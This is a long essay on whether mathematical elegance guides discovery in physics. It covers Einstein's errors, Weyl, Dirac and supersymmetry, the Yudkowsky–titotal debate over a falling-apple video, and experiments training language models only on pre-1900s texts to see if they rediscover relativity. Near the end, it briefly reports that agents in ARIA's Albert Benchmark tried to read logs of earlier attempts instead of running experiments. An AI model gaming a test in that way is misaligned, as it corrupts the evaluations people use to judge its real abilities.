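At the distance $r=A$, the Schwarzschild radius, the first coefficient is zero and the second is infinite. For the Sun this radius is about three kilometres, deep inside the star, where the formula doesn't apply. But if a star collapsed to less than that size, it would be a black hole, and nothing could get back out through the surface at $r=A$. Someone falling in would notice nothing special at that surface. The infinity comes from the coordinates, just as the lines of longitude all meet at the North Pole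 because of the way people draw maps.

Einstein thought spacetime broke down at this radius. When the mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked him in 1922 what would happen if a star were that compact, Einstein said it would be an unimaginable misfortune for the theory. The physicist Georges Lemaître showed in 1933 that a change of coordinates removes the infinity. Two years later, Einstein and his assistant Nathan Rosen were still willing to alter the field equations to avoid the infinity.

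This is now considered an elementary mistake, but Norton (2025), in *Einstein against black holes*, shows that Einstein had a reason for it. He accepted a change of coordinates only if each event kept exactly one label in both systems, and the change that removes the infinity gives a single event every possible value of $t$. Hilbert imposed the same condition. When the geometer Felix Klein told Einstein in 1918 that a change of coordinates would remove a similar infinity in another spacetime, Einstein explained his objection and Klein conceded. Three leading experts therefore agreed about what was physically admissible, but later observations of black holes contradicted them.

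In 1936 Einstein and Rosen found another infinity in their equations and concluded that gravitational waves, which Einstein had predicted twenty years earlier, do not exist. Krauss tells the story in Scientific American's *What Einstein Got Wrong*. *Physical Review* sent their paper to a referee, Howard Robertson, who found the error. Einstein was offended and withdrew the paper. Robertson then explained the mistake to Einstein's new assistant, and Einstein corrected the paper before another journal printed it. Detectors in the United States first registered gravitational waves in 2015.

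Einstein's equations also implied that the universe could not be static. He added the cosmological constant in 1917 to keep it static, and according to Lemaître he later called the idea of an expanding universe "abominable" physics. Krauss notes that the constant could not have worked, because the slightest disturbance would have set the universe expanding or collapsing.

In all three cases the equations were right, and Einstein went wrong by not trusting them. But his mathematical taste misled him about quantum mechanics, the most successful new theory of the 1920s. He called Werner Heisenberg's version of it "a true witches' multiplication table".

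### Vortex atoms, Weyl, Dirac and supersymmetry

Cases from other physicists are harder to choose fairly. Four theories stand out because physicists admired their form before any decisive test and their outcomes differed. They are useful as examples, but all four are famous, so they can't be used to estimate how often elegance has led physicists right.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed in 1867 that atoms are vortices in the ether, like smoke rings. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that a vortex in a frictionless fluid lasts forever, which would explain why atoms are permanent. Rings knotted in different ways could be different elements. British physicists worked on the idea for more than twenty years, but it led to much mathematics and hardly any physical results. No experiment clearly refuted it. In 1903 Albert Michelson wrote that the theory "ought to be true even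 if it is not".

Weyl's unified theory of 1918 failed because, as Einstein objected, a clock's rate would depend on where it had been. In that theory, the length of an object carried along a path changes by the factor

$$e^{\int \phi_\mu dx^\mu},$$

where $\phi_\mu$ represents the electromagnetic potential. After the arrival of quantum mechanics, Fritz London and then Weyl himself saw that the idea works if the factor is

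$$e^{\frac{iq}{\hbar}\int A_\mu dx^\mu},$$

with $q$ the particle's charge, $\hbar$ Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$, and $A_\mu$ the potential. The $i$, the square root of minus one, turns a change of length into a change in the phase of the particle's quantum wave, which leaves clocks alone. Physicists now describe all the forces except gravity with theories of this type. Weyl had a good idea in 1918, but he was wrong about what it applied to.

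Dirac's equation of 1928 gave the electron's spin without further assumptions. It also allowed electrons with negative energy, because relativity fixes only the square of the energy:

$$E=\pm\sqrt{p^2c^2+m^2c^4}.$$

Here $p$ is momentum and $m$ is mass. Dirac first tried to connect the unwanted solutions with protons. Others objected that the particles would need the same mass as the electron, and in 1931 he predicted a new particle with that mass. Carl Anderson found this particle, the positron, in cosmic rays the next year. In the same 1931 paper, Dirac argued that single magnetic poles could exist and wrote that "one would be surprised if Nature had made no use of it", but nobody has found one.

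Supersymmetry, which dates from the early 1970s, pairs every kind of matter particle with a force-carrying partner, and vice versa. It appealed to theorists because it gave nature a larger symmetry and because the partners would explain why the Higgs particle is not far heavier. The second argument relies on naturalness, the expectation that a fundamental theory should not need finely adjusted constants. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, began searching for the partners in 2010. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (van Dongen, 2021) reports that it had found none. Theorists can assume that the partners are too heavy for the collider to detect, but they then have to adjust constants finely again. Smolin concludes that supersymmetry combined with naturalness appears to be ruled out. The standard model of particle physics, which he calls "very ugly", has outlasted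 its more beautiful rivals.

### Hossenfelder and the defenders

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thinks that the failure to find new particles reveals a fault in how theorists work. In her 2018 book *Lost in Math*, she blames their reliance on beauty. In a 2017 *Nature Physics* article, which van Dongen quotes, she wrote that theories multiply according to what attracts citations and funding, and that "social and cognitive biases" have caused "a serious systemic failure".

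Nima Arkani-Hamed and Herman Verlinde, both in Princeton, describe the field as a search for "Truth with capital T" that teaches students to question their assumptions. That may be true of the training, but it doesn't answer Hossenfelder's criticism, because careful people can share a preference unrelated to truth.

Cosmologists have answered a similar charge more specifically. In 2017 three critics wrote that inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, had been revised so many times that it could no longer be tested. Alan Guth and 32 others replied that inflation is a class of models, that some of its main predictions had come true, and that physicists had built the standard model of particle physics the same way, by adjusting it to new data. Supporters of supersymmetry have no confirmed prediction to cite, though they could also say that it is a class of models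 and that the collider has excluded only some of them.

The number of physicists who admire a theory is also weak evidence if they learned their taste from one another. Van Dongen cites a 2020 survey by Gilbert and Loveridge, which found that quantum gravity researchers' views depended heavily on the tradition they came from. String theorists came from particle physics, while supporters of the main rival approach, loop quantum gravity, came from relativity. The survey did not test whether either group's taste leads to true theories.

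### Whether anyone could learn to do it

Practising on questions whose answers will become known, as Yudkowsky advises, helps only if people can learn to reason from little evidence. In *Einstein's Speed* he writes that science cannot reliably teach this, possibly because nobody tries. He recommends studying evolutionary psychologists, because he thinks they often have to reason from little evidence and then find out whether they were right. He also guesses that at least six thousand people alive have the raw intelligence to be a world-class genius, so he doesn't think talent is lacking.

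Practice of this kind would produce the track record that Einstein's admirers lack. After about a hundred answered questions, a person would know their success rate to within roughly ten percentage points. Answers come much more slowly in fundamental physics. Physicists working on supersymmetry waited nearly forty years, a whole career, for the Large Hadron Collider. Easier questions are answered sooner, but they usually come with a list of possible answers, whereas Einstein had to construct the theories he was choosing between. Someone who bets on elections may learn how confident to be without getting any better at inventing theories.

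Smolin advises physicists to start from a physical principle, because he thinks Einstein succeeded when he did so and failed when he used mathematics instead. Smolin defines a physical principle as a statement about nature that can be expressed in words and that a single experiment could refute. The equivalence principle fits this definition, but naturalness does not, because it is a requirement on theories that no single experiment can test directly.

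Smolin also describes two of Einstein's habits that others could copy. Einstein noticed when physicists had different explanations for things that no experiment could tell apart, such as gravity and acceleration. And in general relativity, he let the geometry of spacetime change, though earlier theories had fixed it in advance. Smolin suggests doing the same with other fixed parts of physics.

The historical record only partly supports Smolin. Einstein believed that the universe is static and hoped to make all motion relative. Both were ideas about nature, and both misled him. Dirac, by contrast, derived a new particle from an equation whose consequences he disliked. Smolin grants that a demand for greater symmetry helped Maxwell. He has also worked on loop quantum gravity, which does without a fixed spacetime, so the lesson he draws from Einstein favours his own approach. That lesson also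 gives no method for finding a principle. Smolin admits that the search has produced only one new candidate, the idea that a world with gravity is equivalent to one without gravity and with one dimension fewer. It fails his own test, because no single experiment can check it.

The two kinds of advice would work better together. A physicist who follows Smolin still needs to learn whether the principles they find compelling tend to be true, and that requires graded answers of the kind Yudkowsky recommends.

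### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

Most failed attempts are never published. When Einstein's papers were being packed in Princeton in 1982, about 1,800 pages of calculations, mostly from his search for a unified theory, turned up behind the filing cabinets. Sauer reports that they are undated, out of order and still largely unidentified. Historians have little hope of counting other physicists' failed attempts when they can't count those of Einstein, the most closely studied physicist of the twentieth century.

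The rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. With special and general relativity as his two successes, Einstein was right 25 per cent of the time if the *Entwurf* theory and the five unified approaches count as six failures. The rate rises to 67 per cent if the unified approaches count as one failure and the *Entwurf* theory is not counted separately.

Successes are also hard to define. Among the four theories from other physicists, only Dirac's equation clearly succeeded, which gives a rate of 25 per cent. Counting Weyl's idea in its later form raises the rate to 50 per cent. If a future collider then found supersymmetric partners, the rate would rise to 75 per cent.

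Even a complete count would not isolate the effect of elegance. Dirac's equation also had to agree with special relativity and quantum mechanics, both of which had strong experimental support, and those requirements may explain most of its success. To separate the two effects, someone would need to compare elegant theories with plainer ones that met the same requirements. They would also need to know which theories physicists considered elegant before the results came in, and hardly anyone wrote that down.

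## Whether a better reasoner could do it with less data

Einstein found general relativity with hardly any new measurements, so a better reasoner might have needed even fewer. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) describes an extreme case, in which an AI far more capable than any human thinks of the theory while watching an apple fall. Nobody can run that experiment, but in 2026 several researchers trained language models, programs that learn to predict text, on documents written before relativity to see whether the models would arrive at later ideas by themselves.

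### Three frames of a falling apple

The essay is mostly a story. On an Earth where people like Einstein are common, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After seven weeks people have about four million bits, which form a grid. They study it for ten years, until a second grid arrives. Both grids could be pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space, and physicists guess the laws that govern those objects. They have to make a major change to their theory after the third grid, but later ones bring hardly any surprises.

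Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would "invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame. It might rank Newtonian mechanics higher, but it would be considering general relativity directly. It might guess the theory from the first frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

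The third frame is the first that could reveal acceleration. At 30 frames per second, a falling apple covers about 1.1 centimetres more between the second and third frames than between the first and second. A webcam can detect that, but checking whether the acceleration is constant requires a fourth frame.

The argument uses an upper limit on how much data can rule out. One bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and a small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has about 7.4 million bits. The essay's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its program. This would take infinite computing power. Most of the image's bits are also redundant, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and Yudkowsky accepts that a redundant message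 carries no more information than its compressed version.

### What a video of an apple leaves out

titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, replied in April 2023 that the passage is wrong or at least misleading. A single image does rule out a vast number of possible worlds, and two or three might reveal that solid objects exist in three dimensions and can accelerate. But the gains soon shrink. Once a superintelligence knows that the apple accelerates steadily, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

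The video also doesn't show that masses attract each other. By Newton's law, two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. titotal puts the force at 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons and gives an acceleration more than ten times too small, mainly because the post does not divide the force by the apple's mass, but the argument still holds with the correct figures. In ten seconds each apple would move about a millionth of a millimetre, while a gentle breeze would push it with several billion times the force. On video the apples fall side by side, which looks like evidence against mutual attraction to a viewer who has never heard of the Earth.

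To measure the small gravitational force between two objects, an experimenter has to eliminate everything else that could move them. Henry Cavendish did this in the 1790s with a torsion balance, a ball of about 160 kilograms and an enclosure that kept out draughts. titotal concludes that intelligence cannot replace observations that isolate the right variable.

A video of a falling apple also doesn't show the difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's. titotal names the two classic tests, Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight, and the video captures neither. (titotal gives the anomaly in Mercury's orbit as 38″ per century, but it should be 43″.) Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion. Over a one-metre fall, that is about a nanometre, and one pixel of a webcam image covers about a million times that distance.

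Einstein's example supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. Other people had spent centuries isolating the effects Einstein relied on, from Galileo's falling bodies to the planetary orbits. His success is evidence that a good reasoner can do a lot with a few well-chosen results, but an arbitrary video does not contain such results.

### Considering a theory and believing it

titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would give Newton's theory a high probability and general relativity a decently high one. The essay claims less, only that general relativity would be among the theories under consideration. titotal anticipates this reading and answers that a monkey at a typewriter could write down the equations too. How much the claim amounts to therefore depends on how far down the list the theory would come.

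Since the video cannot separate the two theories, it leaves their odds as they were. In Solomonoff induction the starting odds depend on the length of the programs. If Einstein's theory takes $n$ more bits to specify than Newton's, then

$$\frac{P(\text{Einstein}\mid\text{video})}{P(\text{Newton}\mid\text{video})}\approx 2^{-n}.$$

With 20 extra bits, general relativity would be about a millionth as probable as Newton's theory, and a superintelligence might well still consider it. With 100 extra bits, the ratio would be below $10^{-30}$, and the phrase "under direct consideration" would hardly fit.

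Nobody knows the right value of $n$. titotal thinks Newton's theory is clearly simpler than general relativity, and says that anyone programming a falling apple would use neither and just make it accelerate downwards at a fixed rate. A commenter objected that this confuses how long a law takes to state with how hard it is to compute. The equations for the force inside atomic nuclei are short, and physicists find them elegant, but nobody can solve them in general. Programmers also round off positions without believing that space comes in steps. The commenter suspected that Newton's theory looks shorter partly because people take flat space for granted and count only the symbols needed to describe curved space.

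In reply, titotal conceded that general relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew, and that Einstein was right to infer it. But a superintelligence with three frames would know nothing about electromagnetism or the speed of light. The commenter did not defend the three-frame claim and acknowledged that it might be overstated.

A hypothesis also has to contain more than physical laws, because a law of gravity can't predict pixels by itself. It needs what another commenter called bridge rules, which specify that there is a camera, that it is pointing at an apple, and that both are on a planet of a certain size. These rules probably take far more bits than the law. Solomonoff induction penalizes every bit equally, so it could give more weight to a hypothesis with more complicated laws if shorter bridge rules made up the difference. A third participant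 guessed that the laws would fit into a kilobyte and the bridge rules into about a megabyte, and that a few images could supply that much information, but nobody in the discussion did the calculation.

Another of titotal's objections is weaker. To explain the fall by attraction, the superintelligence has to assume an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as anything in the picture, and titotal thinks Ockham's razor counts heavily against that. But a large number can have a short description, and the exponent 25 takes only five bits to write.

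At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and of grass are computer graphics, made with software that uses neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity. Some commenters answered that an intelligent being must have made the pictures, and that few possible laws of physics allow intelligent beings to exist. That would narrow the range of possible laws, but a reasoner who can't tell a photograph from an animation must still consider worlds where apples follow no general law.

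The weak form of Yudkowsky's claim may well be true of a reasoner with unlimited computing power. But such a reasoner would have found general relativity by exploring mathematics, and observing the apple would have contributed almost nothing.

### A cutoff in 1911

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs Google DeepMind, proposed a test closer to Einstein's situation. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he wants to train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity independently, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he would call it artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

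The choice of cutoff year matters a great deal, because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity, the equivalence principle, the redshift and his first figure for the bending of starlight. Ricci and Levi-Civita's calculus for curved spaces was ten years old. A model with a 1911 cutoff would have the thought experiment of the accelerating lift in its data, but would still have to infer that the metric represents gravity and then find the field equations, which took Einstein from 1912 to 1915.

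Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses a version of the test in which the training data ends in 1901 and the goal is special relativity, and predicts that AI would fail. The article argues that a model might notice the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's equations but would try to resolve it within the old framework, because it learned from old texts what counts as reasonable. This underestimates the old texts, since Mach had attacked absolute time in 1883 and Einstein read him.

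### Models that have read only old texts

*Nature* reported on attempts of this kind in September 2026. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarises the report for China's *Science and Technology Daily* and says AI is still a long way from a breakthrough like Einstein's.

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis, or GPT-1900, on texts from before 1900. He wanted it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it the thought experiment with the lift and descriptions of experimental findings, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested, when given the photoelectric effect, that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the light quanta that Einstein proposed in 1905. According to Zhang, the model usually failed and tended to imitate the phrases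 of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related.

Hla first trained the model on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, and then on physics texts. After that he used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its answers earn higher scores. According to his page for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model had to explain why nineteenth-century physics could not account for the photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot bodies or radioactive decay. That version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and a later one did better.

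These hints helped the model a great deal. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results, and Hla could pick the ones that mattered because he knew what came next. The hint about the lift supplies the central idea of general relativity, which Einstein did not have until 1907. With reinforcement learning, later knowledge can also enter through the scores if the person or program awarding them knows the right answer.

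Another source of help was leakage, meaning text from after the cutoff that slips into the training data. Hla says on the page for a stricter version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, that the standard 22-billion-token model "includes some post-1900 data". The version that scored 0.58 seems to have started from that model. Leakage should make the problem easier, so it can't explain a failure, though it would cast doubt on a success.

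Other date-limited models differ in size and cutoff. Hla chose a later cutoff for *GPT-1905*, whose training data covers Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. The *History LLMs* come closest to Hassabis's cutoff date. The largest of the date-limited models is talkie, which Nick Levine, an independent computer scientist, built with two colleagues.

| Model | Latest texts | Parameters (adjustable numbers) | Training text, in tokens |
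|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | before 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion |
| GPT-1905 | before 1905 | 3.3 billion | 40 billion |
| History LLMs | 1913 | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| talkie | end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, mention Hassabis's question, but their model cannot be used to answer it, because English-language books and journals had been explaining general relativity for more than ten years by 1930. They tested the model on other things it could not have read about, such as writing short programs in Python, a modern programming language, after seeing a few examples. It produced only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. For instance, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

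Leakage was hard to prevent even with a filter for anachronisms, because scanned books may have the wrong date or a modern introduction. The model can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in the 1930s and give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also had current AI models grade its answers and chat with it to teach it to hold a conversation, and acknowledge that this influences its behaviour.

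The failures of these models provide little evidence about whether machines can reason as Einstein did, because the models are weak at everything. Scanning errors are one cause. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions by people, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. They estimate that more than a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. The models that solved hard mathematical problems in 2026 are far more capable than that.

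GPT-1905 and talkie were also trained mainly on English texts. Einstein wrote his 1907 review and his 1911 paper on starlight in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita published their calculus in French. A fair test of Hassabis's idea would need training data that includes the physics journals of continental Europe, with their formulas transcribed correctly.

The models that do not already know general relativity are thus not very capable. Training a date-limited model on large numbers of computer-generated mathematical exercises might improve its reasoning without teaching it any later physics, as long as the exercises did not include the geometry that Einstein needed.

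### Zahavy's argument from scarce data

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that language models would fail Hassabis's test for a deeper reason. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, builds on a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. It shows a leap from sense experience up to axioms, then a descent by logic to conclusions that experience can test. Zahavy connects this to the philosopher Charles Peirce's three kinds of inference:

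- Deduction applies a known rule to a case and works out the result.
- Induction finds a rule from many cases and their results.
- Abduction proposes a new explanation for something surprising, as Le Verrier did when he attributed Mercury's motion to an unknown planet.

Zahavy argues that Einstein cannot have used induction, because there was almost nothing to generalise from. Newton's theory fitted the observations extremely well, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, on that planet. A machine-learning system improves by reducing its errors, and errors so close to zero would not have led it to rebuild the theory of space and time. Zahavy makes the same argument against the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who describes discovery as the search for ever shorter programs that reproduce the data.

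Someone could reply that Einstein was compressing the laws of physics rather than the data, by uniting gravity with inertia. Zahavy answers that the simplicity appeared only at the end. Einstein first went through wrong equations and a large amount of new mathematics. A system that always preferred the shorter description might have added a hidden planet to Newton's theory and stopped there.

Zahavy thinks a current language model could plausibly handle the deductive part, deriving general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions. It might even find Einstein's mistake about weak fields by dropping one assumption at a time and checking what followed. But he thinks it could not come up with the equivalence principle, because Einstein got that by imagining what a person would feel in a falling or accelerating room, and a language model has only words. He therefore recommends combining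 language models with world models, which simulate an environment and let the AI act in it, so that it could cut a simulated lift's cable and observe the result.

### Which data were scarce

Zahavy is right that measurements of gravity were scarce, but he goes too far in saying that the errors gave no signal. Mercury's excess motion was a signal, though it didn't show what to change. The evidence for the theory also didn't all arrive years later, since Einstein already had the right figure for Mercury in November 1915.

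Zahavy's argument, however, covers only induction from data about gravity. In the hierarchical model of Henderson and colleagues, a reasoner can learn from other laws of nature what kind of law to expect for gravity. Zahavy says that an AI could propose a field theory of gravity by imitating Maxwell's equations, but he classifies this as deduction. Gravity could have turned out to be quite unlike electromagnetism, so expecting a resemblance is induction from one law to another, the step that he says scarce data made impossible.

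The hierarchical model does not explain, though, how anyone thinks of a possibility that no earlier law contains. If Einstein made a leap, it was more likely in thinking of such a possibility than in the lift thought experiment.

The lift thought experiment was closer to existing texts than Zahavy suggests. Newton pointed out in the *Principia* that bodies accelerated equally in the same direction move relative to one another as they would without that acceleration. Combined with Galileo's law, this gives most of the equivalence principle for falling bodies, in text a language model could read. Einstein then extended the principle to light and clocks. He may have needed to imagine bodily sensations to do this, but the only evidence is his own recollection, and his accounts of how he worked were often unreliable. Even if he did need to, it doesn't follow that another kind of reasoner would.

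Zahavy cites an experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues which shows that plentiful data would not have been enough either. In similar work that Zhang describes, Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, then looked for the law of gravity in what it had learned. The model had learned a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. It lacked the expectation that one law holds everywhere, which physicists had learned from the success of earlier laws.

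Zahavy comes close to this view when he suggests, at the end of his discussion, that an inventive AI may need strong beliefs about how the world ought to be structured. Leslie, a writer who discusses the paper, compares such convictions to rules of thumb that direct a search. His examples are Michael Faraday's religious belief that the forces of nature are fundamentally united and Einstein's belief that the universe is a unified whole. An AI could have such convictions without a body. They would still need checking, because Einstein's belief in unity also led him into thirty years of failed theories.

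### Problems that someone had already posed

In January 2026, Zahavy's best evidence that AI could handle the deductive part was its performance in mathematical olympiads and some proofs of open research questions. Stronger evidence came in May 2026, when, as Zhang reports, an AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years.

AI has also improved at textbook physics, or at least was better at it than its earlier scores suggested. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere checked 250 answers marked wrong on six widely used physics tests and found that only 12 contained actual physics errors. After the researchers corrected the faulty questions, scores that had been as low as 30 per cent rose to as much as 94 per cent.

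So Zahavy's concession about deduction seems right. Much of Einstein's work between 1912 and 1915 was deductive. Besso's check that the metric in rotating coordinates does not solve the *Entwurf* equations is a routine calculation, and so is the derivation of Newton's law from a given set of field equations. A current system that knew nothing of relativity could probably have saved Einstein much of the two years he spent on the wrong theory.

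These results do not show that AI can make the other kind of step. Erdős had already stated his conjecture, so the AI that disproved it did not have to choose the question. The historian Benjamin Breen, in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), writes that in his field too, current models do best when experts have already identified the problems and when a proposed answer can be clearly proved or disproved. Chang (2026), in *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, a Russian translation of a *New York Times* article from around the start of December, reports that AI has transformed parts of mathematics but not yet physics.

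Others had partly posed Einstein's problem, too. Poincaré and Minkowski both looked for a law of gravity consistent with special relativity. Einstein changed the problem by requiring that the theory also cover accelerated motion, and nobody could have checked in 1907 whether that was the right requirement.

However, there is no sharp line between solving a problem and having a new idea. Mullainathan told *Nature*, according to Zhang, that the disproof of Erdős's conjecture was a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. He added that the disproof still combined ideas from the existing literature. Einstein also combined existing ideas, including Minkowski's spacetime and Ricci's calculus, so the difference may be one of degree. Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap is therefore hard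 to defend on present evidence, though nobody has shown that they can make it.

An experiment could distinguish between the two views. Researchers would give one copy of a capable model with no knowledge of general relativity everything that physicists knew in early 1907, and give a second copy the same material plus the equivalence principle. If only the second copy made progress toward the theory, Zahavy would be right about the obstacle. Hla's experiment cannot distinguish between the views, because his small model mostly failed even when given the lift thought experiment.

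### Tests that do not depend on old texts

Some newer tests try to work around the shortage of capable models that weren't trained on the discoveries being tested. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, gives current models known discoveries as puzzles, with the technical vocabulary removed, and checks whether they can reconstruct the solution. This is easy to run, but a model may recognise a famous idea without its usual words, so it would be hard to tell whether a success came from reasoning or recall.

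In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI can independently rediscover breakthroughs such as relativity, evolution or quantum mechanics. In their version, the AI can request experiments but gets no result for any that would have been impossible at the time. This answers part of titotal's complaint about the apple video, because the AI can choose which variables to isolate. Being able to request experiments would have helped Einstein less, because the measurement he most wanted, the bending of starlight, had to wait for an eclipse.

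The Albert Benchmark, which the British research agency ARIA (2026) described in June, avoids history altogether by having AI agents discover the rules of simulated worlds through experiments. No old book contains those rules, but there was another form of leakage. When logs of earlier attempts were visible, some agents tried to read them instead of doing experiments. Even without such shortcuts, an agent knows that there are hidden rules and that its task is to find them, whereas in 1907 most physicists saw no need for a new theory of gravity that would also cover accelerated motion.
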